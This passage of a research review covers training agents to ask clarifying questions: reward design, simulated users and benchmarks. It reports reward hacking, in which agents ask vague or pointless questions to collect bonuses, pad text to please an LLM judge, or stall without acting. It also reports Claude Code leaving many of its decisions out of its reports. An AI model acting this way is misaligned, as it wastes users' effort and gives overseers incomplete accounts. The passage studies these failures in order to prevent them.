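Khebour and Krishnaswamy's own method, BACE, does not change the imitation model's weights. At each turn, the imitation model writes one question and one answer, and a chooser picks between them. The chooser uses the same underlying 7-billion-weight language model, with 27.7 million added weights. It receives a running list of the objects that the user's replies have not ruled out, and figures such as how much the proposed question is expected to reduce uncertainty.

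Training begins with 150 episodes in which the researchers try both options at every step, measuring the agent's reward if it answers immediately and if it asks first. This gives the chooser a direct comparison, which ordinary rollouts rarely provide. Reinforcement learning then continues over the real training episodes, with the usual reward for the answer and penalty for each question.

All five runs ended with a reward of 0.940 or 0.941 and made the same choices on 2,481 of the 2,483 test episodes. BACE effectively tied with imitation. It succeeded on about one fewer episode among those needing two questions, and about four more among those needing three or more.

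In more than 99 percent of its decisions, the chooser asked a question when more than one object remained and otherwise answered. A programmer could write that rule in one line, given the list of remaining objects. BACE has a hand-written procedure that keeps this list almost perfectly up to date, whereas GRPO and ArCHer had to work out from the conversation which objects were left. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of BACE's lead comes from the list and how much from separating the decision to ask or answer from the writing.

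A test with a weaker writer gives better evidence for the chooser. That writer, a model that had imitated only the real episodes, received a reward of 0.908 by itself. Adding a chooser trained on 2,000 episodes raised the reward to 0.945, higher than any result in the main comparison. The combined system often asked one more question than the oracle, but it was right 99.5 percent of the time.

Choosing well when to ask cannot make up for poor questions. When a user asked about the price of a hoodie and 39 objects could fit, BACE asked whether it was in the left or right half of the scene, which left 20, and then the top or bottom half, which left ten. It was right to ask a third question, but the frozen model proposed left or right again, so the agent learned nothing and guessed wrong. The imitation model, which chose its own questions, had its answer after asking about the review score and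 the available sizes.

*PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the work similarly in a simulated household robot that helps the same people over several days. One component infers what the person is trying to do, another infers which task would help, and an "ask head" decides whether to check first. A version trained by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for asking questions, achieved strong accuracy while asking less often than most prompted versions.

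They judge the result by dividing accuracy by one plus the average number of questions per step. This measure penalizes questions heavily. A robot that is right half the time without asking scores 0.5. If it asked one question at every step, it would have to be right every time to score 0.5 again. Each question would therefore have to raise accuracy by 50 percentage points to offset its penalty, compared with 5 in Khebour and Krishnaswamy's game. The two measures could easily rank the same pair of agents in opposite orders.

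### OpenAI's written guidance

A developer can also write down when a model should ask. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public document about how it wants its models to behave. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version included a default to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. This default was a guideline, the kind of instruction that context can most easily override. In a later version, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate.

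OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec on October 29, 2026 around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the new text calls for a model that receives an ambiguous request to cover all the possibilities if it can. It should check with users who might regret the request on reflection, and otherwise seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. Covering the possibilities is equivalent to giving several answers in Berant and colleagues' experiment, except that OpenAI sets no penalty for the extra words.

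Suppose a user has asked ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse, and later requests a chocolate cake. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the model should ask one simple question and place the order if the user confirms. If the user orders cupcakes for a child's class, it should ask nothing. It should also remember details from earlier conversations, such as the names of a user's restaurants, so the user doesn't have to repeat them.

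The guidance also lets the model state its assumptions instead of asking a question or silently guessing. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), when a user wants help comparing job offers, the model may rely on priorities they mentioned before, such as predictable hours, if it makes those assumptions visible and lets the user correct them. When the assumptions are right, the user doesn't have to do anything further. None of the trained agents above had this option, and CIGAsk's bonus would penalize it on an ambiguous request because the agent would not have asked a question.

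Written guidance can account for the user's history and the harm a mistake would do, which ambiguity labels and fixed penalties per question leave out. But phrases such as "as appropriate" don't set a threshold, so the model still has to learn one from training. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully follow its updated guidelines and is exploring training methods to change that.

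## Over-asking, empty questions and stalling

Developers add a reward for asking in order to improve the final answer, but an agent can also earn that reward with questions that do not help the user. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without serving the reward's purpose. The agent may over-ask, posing questions when the user's reply cannot improve the answer enough to justify the user's effort, or it may stall, asking more questions when it should answer or act.

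### A bonus for every question

Suppose a developer pays the agent a bonus *b* for each question and charges *c* for the user's time. If *V*ₖ is the expected reward for the best final answer after *k* questions, the whole conversation is worth

$$V_k + k\,(b - c)$$

On average, a reply never makes the best available answer worse, so *V*ₖ does not fall as *k* grows. If *b* is larger than *c*, the second term rises with every question, so the best policy is to keep asking until it reaches the limit.

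For example, suppose the request is clear because only one jacket in the shop fits the user's description. The agent earns 1 for naming it at once. If each question earns a bonus of 0.3 and a penalty of 0.1, and the limit is three questions, the agent can ask three pointless questions first and earn 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6. Without a limit, it may never answer. Even if each turn of delay shrinks a reward by a tenth, asking questions forever earns 0.2 + 0.18 + 0.162 and so on, which adds up to 2, twice the reward for naming the jacket at once.

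A bonus smaller than the penalty for asking is safer but achieves little, because it only lowers the penalty for useful and useless questions alike. In CIGAsk, Li and colleagues instead avoid the problem by giving the bonus at most once per conversation, so a second question earns no further bonus.

### Rewards that cancel out

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which extra rewards are safe to add. In one of their examples, trainers rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in small circles near the start.

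Their solution gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and pays the agent only for changes in potential:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here *s*′ is the next state, and γ is the factor by which a reward shrinks for each turn of delay. Ng and colleagues proved that adding *F* to any reward leaves the best policies unchanged, and that any extra reward without this form makes the wrong policies best in some task.

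The case without discounting (γ = 1) shows why the theorem holds. Summing the rewards over the conversation adds each intermediate potential once and subtracts it once, which leaves the final potential minus the initial one. If the final potential is zero, the total depends only on the starting state, which the agent cannot influence.

The log-likelihood gain, which rewards a question for making a hidden target more probable, almost fits this pattern. Let the potential be ℓ(*Y* | *h*), the log-likelihood of the target *Y* given the conversation *h*. Over *T* questions, the undiscounted gains add up to

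$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\ell(Y \mid h_{t+1}) - \ell(Y \mid h_t)\big] = \ell(Y \mid h_T) - \ell(Y \mid h_0)$$

This is called a telescoping sum because everything between the first and last terms cancels. If the agent asks "Which year?", is told "2019", and the probability of the right figure rises from one half to 1, the question earns a reward of 0.69. If the agent asks again and gets the same answer, the probability stays at 1 and the repeat earns nothing, so any penalty for asking makes its net reward negative. A log-likelihood cannot exceed 0, so the total reward is at most −ℓ(*Y* | *h*₀), however many questions the agent asks.

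### Paying for knowledge the answer doesn't need

The telescoping sum still changes the task because the term ℓ(*Y* | *h*_T) remains at the end. To satisfy the theorem, the trainer has to set the potential to zero when the agent answers, which means subtracting that term from the final turn's reward. Otherwise the agent keeps the reward for knowing more, even when its answer is no better.

Take the user who asks for the price of a brown jacket when two brown jackets, equally likely, both cost $80. If the target is the exact jacket the user means, a question about the zip gains 0.69 without changing the answer:

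| Behaviour | Answer | Information | Charge | Total | Correction at the end | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "$80" at once | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | +0.69 | 1.69 |
| Asks about the zip, then answers "$80" | 1 | 0.69 | −0.10 | 1.59 | 0 | 1.59 |

Without the correction, the useless question comes out ahead by 0.59. With it, the question loses by 0.10, exactly its charge.

CIGAsk has no such correction. It targets the right answer rather than the user's intent, so it would not reward the zip question. However, it still rewards a helpful reply that the agent then misuses.

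The correction may be worth leaving out because it makes the information rewards add up to the same total in every rollout that shares a request and an intent. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so if it compares only the totals of whole conversations, the information rewards cancel out. They can speed up learning only if training credits each turn separately.

### What clipping and normalization change

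Rewards used in practice depart further from the theorem. CIGAsk clips each gain to between −0.5 and 2 and then multiplies it by 0.3, so gains and losses no longer always cancel. Suppose a confusing reply lowers the log-likelihood by 2 and the next reply restores it. The log-likelihood is unchanged overall, but the agent earns 0.3 × (−0.5 + 2) = 0.45. Clipping can also favour splitting a question in two. One question that gains 4 earns the maximum of 0.6, while two questions that each gain 2 earn 1.2 in total.

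CIGAsk normalizes the information rewards within each group, which removes any bonus that every question gets, because that bonus is part of the average it subtracts. But normalizing also makes the scores relative, so gains of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, just as gains of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 would. Training therefore still strongly reinforces the best question in a group where every question is nearly useless. A repeated question's score should be zero, but it is negative if the other questions in the group are better and positive if they are worse.

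InfoPO's reward would not telescope even without these steps, because it scores a different message every turn and so can't be written as the change in a single potential. Kong and colleagues also average over all kinds of turns, including tool calls. Questions are therefore compared with actions, and a question that draws a long reply can score higher than a useful lookup.

Normalization is still worthwhile in practice. Without it, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on the programming tasks in ColBench fell from 42.6 to 29.8 percent. The theorem shows only that a reward of the wrong form can mislead an agent in some task, so experiments are needed to determine whether it does in a particular one.

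### An untrained model that asks in the wrong places

A model can over-ask without being rewarded for asking. In Khebour and Krishnaswamy's game, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B was told only to respond as a shopping assistant. It asked more often on clear episodes than on ambiguous ones, although few of its questions were attempts to clarify anything. In one clear episode, it said it had added a black coat to the user's cart and then wrote, "Is there anything else you need help with?" This counted as a question because it ended in a question mark. On the development set, 368 of its first replies counted as questions, but 234 of those were similar offers or follow-ups, and only 6 asked which object the user meant. The model was therefore even worse at resolving ambiguity than its ask rate suggests.

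Khebour and Krishnaswamy also tried several prompts. The table compares these prompts with the model that imitated an oracle. The rewards include the game's usual penalty of 0.1 per question.

| Behaviour | Asks on clear episodes | Skips ambiguous ones | Right object | Questions per episode | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to answer at once | 0% | 100% | 79.2% | 0 | 0.584 |
| Told only to respond | 51.9% | 73.9% | 78.2% | 0.79 | 0.486 |
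| Told to ask once, then answer | 100% | 0% | 89.2% | 1.00 | 0.684 |
| Told to reason about ambiguity first | 78.6% | 16.5% | 85.5% | 1.91 | 0.518 |
| Asks if less than 60% confident | 0% | 40.2% | 84.5% | 0.44 | 0.646 |
| Imitates the oracle | 0% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.43 | 0.938 |

Even when it reasoned about ambiguity, the model asked needless questions in 78.6 percent of clear episodes, where the list contains only one object. The confidence rule made no errors on these episodes, but only because a model that divides its confidence among the listed objects must give a single object 100 percent.

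Always asking one question earned the highest reward of any untrained behaviour, even though about two thirds of those questions were unnecessary. If the penalty per question were above 0.2, the model that never asks would earn more. How serious a high ask rate on clear requests is therefore depends on how valuable the user's time is.

Imitating the oracle eliminated the problem in this game, where the length of the list reveals the answer. But training a model to ask can itself cause over-asking when the signs of ambiguity are less obvious. For example, after training, CIGAsk's 7-billion-parameter model questioned 26.0 percent of clear requests.

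### Questions that could fit any conversation

An agent can ask "Could you tell me more?" without understanding the request, yet the question can draw a long reply that changes everything the agent does next. Rewarding questions whose answers change the agent's behaviour might therefore favour this one over a precise question.

Kong and colleagues tested InfoPO for this after training. They defined a targeted question as one that asks for a specific detail the task needs, such as an order number, and an open question as a broad one that names no missing detail. They looked at the 10% of turns with the highest information rewards. For comparison, they also trained a version without InfoPO's gate. The gate reduces the weight of the information reward when the rollouts in a group have different outcomes.

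| Measure | InfoPO | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the top turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Open questions among the top turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average information reward, targeted | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Average information reward, open | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Targeted minus open, at similar response length | 0.319 | −0.055 |
| Turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

With the gate, targeted questions clearly earn more than open ones. Removing it gives open questions a slight advantage, makes conversations 30 percent longer, and lowers success on ColBench from 42.6 to 36.8 percent. This is good evidence that an information reward can teach an agent to ask empty questions when the task's own reward has too little influence.

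It is less clear that the gate has to adapt to each group. The gate's formula never gives a value above 0.5, so removing the gate at least doubles the weight of the information reward if nothing else changes. A smaller fixed weight might work just as well. In a separate test, InfoPO performed steadily with base weights from 0.1 to 0.5 and much worse at 2.0, which fits the simpler explanation that the gate helps by keeping the weight small.

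Even in the full version, open questions earned more than half as much reward as targeted ones. Some of that reward may be deserved, since "How can I help you today?" is a sensible way to begin a customer-service conversation. But InfoPO therefore relies on the task reward to limit such questions. CLARITI's reward excludes them directly by withholding later points from questions that would suit any bug report. Scoring replies against a known target helps only if the simulated user doesn't reveal everything when asked a vague question.

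### Questions that ask nothing

Some of CIGAsk's clarification turns contained no usable question because the model answered itself or only restated the request. Two invented examples for the carryforward request are "Which period do you mean? The end of 2019" and "You are asking about the operating loss carryforward." The simulated user has nothing to respond to, so its reply adds little.

A model can answer its own question because it has learned to continue text by any speaker. One safeguard is to train it only on the agent's side of a conversation, as Kong and colleagues do by leaving the user's messages out of the training loss.

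CIGAsk's information reward counts only what the user's reply adds, so the model gets no reward for writing "2019" itself.

Li and colleagues also subtract 0.3 for a malformed question. That may not be enough to deter one when the request is ambiguous, because asking then earns 0.3 and not asking loses 0.3. If a malformed question still counts as asking, it scores a net zero, which is 0.3 better than not asking.

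Yet the bonus reduced these failures overall, perhaps because the model rarely asked questions without the bonus and so got little practice. Li and colleagues give no absolute rate, so it is hard to tell how common the failures were.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy had a similar problem when training with ArCHer. After the marker for a question, their model often wrote an object's number instead of naming a property to ask about, and more than half of its questions revealed nothing. They fixed this by choosing the property from the permitted ones, according to the model's own probabilities, and letting the model write only the wording.

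### Text that pleases a judge

Similar tricks can work on an LLM judge. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to predict what a person would say next in everyday conversations. A judge compared each prediction with the real reply, giving up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the relevant information. They trained other versions without a judge, to assign higher probability to the real replies.

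Two people then chose between model replies and real ones in 100 conversations, without knowing which was which:

| Training | Judge's score, out of 2 | Average log-probability of real replies | Model's reply preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge, no reasoning | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge, with reasoning | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |
| Imitating real replies | – | −1.72 | 47.25% |
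| Likelihood of real replies, with reasoning | – | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the replies became less human. Having the model reason before replying raised its scores further but made it worse at predicting what people would say. The judge-trained models also never won a comparison with a real reply. The fall in log-probability would be weak evidence on its own, because training that narrows a model's range of replies can also cause it.

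A likely cause is that the criteria award a point for completeness, which extra text can earn by adding a missing detail, but don't penalize padding. The judge was also the same small model used in training, and a stronger judge might be harder to fool.

This is only indirect evidence about clarifying questions, because the model was playing the human and the failures that Gandhi and colleagues emphasize are wordiness, needless affirmations and tangents. Deng, Li and colleagues studied a closer case, a customer-service questioner trained on the ratings of a judge that scored questions without testing whether the replies helped. It asked more than twice as many questions as the version trained on information gain, and on airline tasks it did more harm than good.

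Both results suggest checking the judge's scores during training against something the judge does not control, such as real replies or completed tasks.

### Agents that never get to the answer

There is little direct evidence that rewards cause stalling. The clearest case of training causing stalling came from imitation. When Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its questions alone, it lost the ability to answer and kept asking. Agents trained using InfoPO without its gate showed a milder form, taking about three extra turns on average, but they eventually stopped asking.

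Over-asking can also occur in agents without special training. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (Levy, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who wants to change the boots in an order to size 8. The customer gives a name and ZIP code but cannot supply the order number or remember the email address. A prompted agent asks for the missing details sixteen times and never changes the order, although it could have found the account from the name and ZIP code.

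An outcome reward does little to stop an agent from repeating a question. If the agent is going to fail anyway, it gets the same reward for failing after one question as after sixteen. With a penalty of 0.1 per question, the fifteen repeats would lower its reward by 1.5. But this penalty can backfire if a wrong answer is penalized by 1 and running out of turns has no penalty of its own. An agent that is sure to be wrong would then lose less by using up several turns on questions than by answering. AskBench removes this incentive by penalizing an agent twice as much for never answering as for answering wrongly.

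Researchers often add such penalties as a precaution, so a penalty is not evidence that an agent stalled. Li and colleagues added a penalty of 0.03 per turn when training CIGAsk on conversations about text passages, to keep long conversations stable, but they do not report results without it. Limits on the number of questions also hide over-asking. CIGAsk and the shopping game both allow three, so an agent that would have kept asking looks much like one that needed only three.

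In that game, the agents trained with GRPO and ArCHer more often had the opposite fault of answering too soon.

Levy and colleagues propose two rates that would reveal both faults: how often an agent stops once it has everything it needs, and how often it keeps asking while something is missing. Their agent learned by sending search queries to a collection of documents, not by asking a user questions. They found that it learned what to ask more readily than when to stop. Even so, without further training, its success rate on retail customer-service tasks was more than double that of a prompted agent, mostly because it looked up information that the prompted agent had asked the customer to provide.

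### What coding agents fail to ask

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eleven coding agents on 2,250 ambiguous programming tasks. GPT-4o made three versions of each of 750 complete problems: one without the goal, one without some technical requirements, and one with a precise term replaced by a vague one. Engineers then reviewed these versions. During the test, a scripted user supplied a missing detail only when the agent asked about it. All the agents had instructions that encouraged clarification, so the results don't show what they do by default.

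| Agent | Missing requirements recovered | Average turn of recovery | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT5-Coder | 95.1% | 1.49 | 0.722 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93.0% | 1.90 | 0.605 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.3% | 1.72 | 0.570 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64.3% | 2.40 | 0.365 |
| Aider with GPT-5 | 39.6% | 1.58 | 0.290 |
| CodeLlama-70B | 38.5% | 1.60 | 0.279 |

These models, all from 2025 or earlier, missed between about 5% and 60% of the requirements. Aider looks quick only because its average turn leaves out the requirements it never recovered. The efficiency score corrects for this by giving full credit for a requirement recovered on the first turn, 0.63 on the second, 0.5 on the third, and nothing if the agent never recovers it.

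GPT5-Coder usually put several questions in one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder asked about one detail and waited for the answer before asking about the next. The score does not penalize useless questions, so an agent that opened with thirty questions, three of them useful, could score a perfect 1. Every task in the benchmark is ambiguous, so it cannot measure how often an agent asks questions about a clear one.

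*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error on 419 underspecified programming tasks, each with a list of key questions, and 80 fully specified tasks. The model could ask up to five questions per task. In the table, an unmatched question is one that covered no new item on the list. Each pair of figures compares the model when simply prompted to ask or write code with the same model using CONTRA, a method that needs no training.

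| Model | Key questions missed: prompted | With CONTRA | Unmatched questions: prompted | With CONTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 63.3% | 40.7% | 49.9% |
| Grok 4.5 | 84.0% | 63.5% | 58.2% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3% | 55.7% | 55.3% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.8% | 65.4% | 79.4% | 63.8% |

Missed questions are a larger problem for GPT-5.5 than unmatched ones. If each matching question covers one item, it asked roughly 15 of every 100 key questions, and roughly 10 others that matched nothing on the lists. Some of the unmatched questions may still have been sensible, since the lists may not include everything a user might care about.

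CONTRA tests whether the reply to a question could change the result. It first generates many possible questions and removes those that are irrelevant or already answered. For each remaining question, it generates two plausible replies, writes three programs for each reply, and runs all six programs on the same inputs. It keeps the question if at least two of the three programs for each reply agree on an output and these two outputs differ. After each real reply, the model chooses another question from the list or stops.

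An older method, ClarifyGPT, asks a clarifying question when programs written from the same request behave differently. Such differences can also come from coding mistakes, which would explain why an average of 83 percent of its questions across the four models were unmatched. With GPT-5-mini, CONTRA's simplest step, reconsidering the list after each reply, contributed most to its accuracy. Without it, the share of unmatched questions rose from 63.8 to 79.0 percent.

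The software around a model also affects how it asks questions. Fang and colleagues ran one model, Qwen3.8-27B, in two coding tools. In Claude Code it missed 93.7 percent of the key questions and asked something on 5 percent of the fully specified tasks. In OpenHands it missed 91.6 percent and asked on 32.5 percent. The model therefore questioned far more users who had left nothing out when it ran in OpenHands, but found only slightly more of the missing details. CONTRA cut the missed share to 79.3 percent and still asked on only 5 percent of the fully specified tasks, although 81 percent of its questions across all tasks were unmatched.

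Asking more key questions improved the programs surprisingly little. With GPT-5.5, CONTRA more than doubled the share of key questions asked, but the share of correct programs rose only from 62.5 to 64.6 percent. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from 56.1 to 57.3 percent. The models may often guess the usual choice correctly or fail to use the reply. Either way, many of the listed questions seem to have had little value for these tests.

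An agent that guesses can at least report the guess. Fang and colleagues examined 40 changes that Claude Code made to real software projects and identified 262 decisions it had taken. Claude Code left 116 of them out of its reports. Only 2.9 percent of the entries for the decisions it did report explained what the request had left open, what the agent chose and what the alternative was. A version of CONTRA that reviews finished work raised this to 46.3 percent, so a developer could correct a wrong guess without answering questions beforehand.

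## Simulated users and real ones

A reward for asking depends on the reply, which in training almost always comes from a user simulator. Suppose the user wants a figure for 2019 and the agent asks "Which year?" If the simulator replies "2019", the question leads to the right figure and earns an information reward. If it replies "2018" by mistake, the same question makes the right figure less likely and earns a negative reward. A flaw in the simulator can therefore mislead the agent as much as a flaw in the reward formula.

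### A simulator that reveals too much

Deng and colleagues ran into this problem when they first trained their customer-service questioner on information gain. They used the standard user prompt from τ-Bench, which includes instructions to reveal the goal gradually and keep the conversation natural. The simulator treated "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" as a cue to reveal the next part of its goal. The questioner soon learned to repeat vague questions like this. It earned high rewards in training but did badly in more complex cases that needed a precise question.

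In the jacket example, where four jackets are equally likely, the colour question earns a reward of log 2, or 0.69. If "Anything else?" prompts the simulator to describe the jacket completely, the probability of the right jacket rises from one quarter to 1, and the vague question earns log 4, or 1.39. The formula correctly rewards the information gained, but the agent has learned nothing about what to ask.

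Deng and colleagues therefore wrote a stricter prompt for training and kept the standard one for testing:

| What the agent writes | Standard prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A specific, relevant question | Answer it | Answer it |
| A question about a detail missing from the goal | Say you don't remember | Say you don't remember |
| A vague question | No special rule | Reply "No, that's all", or ask the agent to be more specific |
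| Placeholder text instead of a question | No special rule | Reply "Who are you talking to?" |

With the strict simulator, "Anything else?" earns a reward of about zero, while the colour question still earns 0.69. Deng and colleagues describe the original failure without giving figures, so it is hard to tell how much the stricter prompt improved the final agent.

Li and colleagues' simulator also pushes back on vague questions. They show it examples of bad replies, such as one that reveals the period, the type of profit and the direction of change all at once.

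A simulated user can give more information than a question asks for, even when the question is specific. In Deng and colleagues' sneaker example, the agent asked only how the customer wanted to pay, but the simulated customer described both pairs of sneakers again before giving the gift card number. Some of the question's reward may have come from that repetition.

The strict simulator isn't necessarily more realistic. Many people would answer "Can you tell me more?" helpfully, and an open question may be the best one for somebody still working out what they want. Strictness prevents one kind of reward hacking, but it could also teach an agent to avoid open questions that would work well with people.

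### Users who always know and never leave

Most simulators receive the user's full intent. They can answer any question about it immediately, and they never get tired or leave. This makes questions look more valuable than they are.

Suppose a reply would raise the expected reward by *V*, and the user can give that reply with probability *q*. If a non-answer gives the agent no information, the question is worth only *qV*. With a penalty of 0.1 per question, asking a simulator that always answers is worthwhile when *V* is above 0.1. If users can answer only 37 percent of the time, *V* has to be above 0.27.

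That percentage is the share of CLARITI's questions that were answerable from the full software issue, even after training that rewarded answerability. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that real users may know more or less than the full issue contains.

Besides taking effort to answer, a question may make the user leave. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and a wrong answer or an abandoned conversation earns −1. If the agent would otherwise have answered correctly, a 5 percent chance that the user leaves lowers the expected reward by 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. A penalty of 0.1 per question would then account for only that risk, and not for the effort of replying.

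A simulated user's patience also affects how many questions seem useful. When Deng and colleagues raised the maximum number of questions per task, average success rose from about 15 to more than 21 percent. Two questions were not enough to improve success, and it stopped improving only beyond a limit of 16. Deng and colleagues suggest that further questions cluttered the conversation and distracted the agent. The experiment could detect that harm because success fell, but it had no way to measure a customer's irritation.

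### Changing the simulator

Li and colleagues tested whether CIGAsk, their method for training clarification on financial questions, needs a simulator as capable as GPT-4o. They replaced it with two smaller open models that received the same information about the user's intent:

| Simulator | Answer score (F1) | F1 after asking | Ask rate, ambiguous | Ask rate, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
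| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.783 | 0.752 | 85.6% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.677 | 0.536 | 46.2% | 13.0% |

The 7-billion-parameter simulator worked almost as well as GPT-4o, but the 3-billion-parameter one did not. Li and colleagues checked eight ambiguous cases by hand and found that the larger of these two open models replied correctly in all eight and the smaller in only one. In one case, the agent asked which expense the user meant. The correct answer was selling, general and administrative expenses, but the smaller simulator said research and development. Asking good questions stops earning reward when the answers are false, which would explain why the agent trained with the smaller simulator learned to ask about half as often.

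Kong and colleagues changed the simulator only at test time. They had trained InfoPO, which rewards replies that change the agent's next message, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. They then tried a prompt designed to prevent the simulated user's mistakes, and a stronger model, GPT-4.1. The table gives average scores for the 7-billion-parameter agent:

| User at test time | UserGym | ColBench | τ²-Bench |
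|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.552 | 0.480 | 0.173 |
| GPT-4o-mini, improved prompt | 0.563 | 0.483 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.558 | 0.502 | 0.215 |

The InfoPO agent did not depend on the simulator it had trained with. Changing the simulated user from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4.1 had the largest effect on τ²-Bench, where the user also has to carry out some steps and can spoil a task that the agent handled well. The change added 4.2 points, more than twice InfoPO's largest lead over competing methods on that benchmark. The paper gives two conflicting results for the airline tasks, and the GPT-4o-mini average used in this comparison fits the lower one.

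All of these simulators were meant to cooperate, so the tests show the effect of the user's competence but not what happens when the user is terse, unsure or impatient.

### Training on role-play, testing on people

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained several assistants that differed only in the simulator they practised with, then tested them with people. The assistants all started as the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the simulators all used the same 14-billion-parameter model. In each practice conversation, the simulator had a goal, such as making a text more concise, and each model sent up to five messages. Two LLM judges scored the whole conversation, and the researchers used GRPO to train the assistant on the average score.

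The simplest simulator was a model told to play a user. Other versions began with a real user's opening message or had a persona, such as an impatient person. For the last simulator, Suh and colleagues fine-tuned the model on people's messages in WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations.

They compared the assistants on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, and in a study with 283 participants. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one:

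| Simulator in training | On WildBench | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-play, real opening message | 59.9% | – |
| Role-play with a persona | 61.3% | – |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Training with the simple role-player raised the assistant's training reward but made no detectable difference to people. People preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the one trained with the role-player in 57.3 percent of comparisons. Suh and colleagues think the role-player's messages are too predictable, so the assistant learns to handle only a narrow range of user behaviour.

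Using a larger model as the role-player did not help much. Switching from a 14- to a 32-billion-parameter model of the same generation raised the win rate on WildBench from 60.0 to 63.3 percent, which is within the margin of error. For fine-tuned simulators, the same increase in size raised it from 68.4 to 75.0 percent.

WildBench also draws on WildChat, which may favour the fine-tuned simulator, so the human comparisons are better evidence. But they cover general chat, and the judges did not score clarifying questions separately. On WildBench, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage was largest in creative writing and not statistically significant in mathematics or coding. A realistic simulator may therefore matter more for help with a speech than for a request like the carryforward question, where one missing detail determines the answer.

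### How real customers differ

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced τ-Bench's simulated customers with 451 human participants across all 165 airline and retail tasks, and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, completed 63.6 percent of tasks with people. It completed more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8 percent.

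For clarification, the main difference is that people put less in each reply than GPT-4o does. People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0 percent of their turns, while GPT-4o did so in 1.0 percent. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, the order number. The person typed only a name and ZIP code, later replied "I am not sure" when asked to identify the order, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and ZIP code in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. An agent trained only with GPT-4o as the user would get little practice at following up incomplete replies.

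This is hard to fix by asking for more realistic behaviour. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. It became less polite and revealed less at the start, as people do. But the share of its turns that expressed uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 percent, compared with 6 percent for people, and its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

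Models fine-tuned to imitate people did not solve the problem either. UserLM-8B, whose training recipe Suh and colleagues followed, scored 62.0, while the best general-purpose model scored 76.0. UserLM-8B sometimes opened the conversation as if it were the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues blame the fine-tuned models' limited ability to follow complicated role-play instructions. A simulator trained on real messages may work well for practice in open conversation but poorly when it has to keep to a detailed hidden goal.

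In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. GPT-4o was the agent for 18 retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, ranging from tasks it had always failed with a simulated user to tasks it had always completed. Its average success rate in simulation was therefore 50 percent. With American participants the average was close, at 45.2 percent, but the gaps were much larger at some levels of difficulty. Tasks with a 60 percent success rate in simulation had only a 39.0 percent rate with people, while tasks that always failed in simulation succeeded 30.8 percent of the time. Some of that rise is to be expected, because the researchers had picked tasks that failed five times out of five.

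Seshadri and colleagues also examined who caused the failures in 45 failed conversations with real people and 45 with simulated users. With real people, the user alone caused 62.2 percent of the failures and the agent alone caused 24.5 percent. With simulated users, those shares were 40.0 and 48.9 percent. They attribute the higher share of user errors among real people to ambiguity, misunderstandings and partly followed instructions. A well-timed question might prevent many such failures, so training with a simulator probably provides too few situations where asking would help.

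The agent succeeded in 50.6 percent of tasks with white American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator's results also reflected the Black speakers' experience less accurately.

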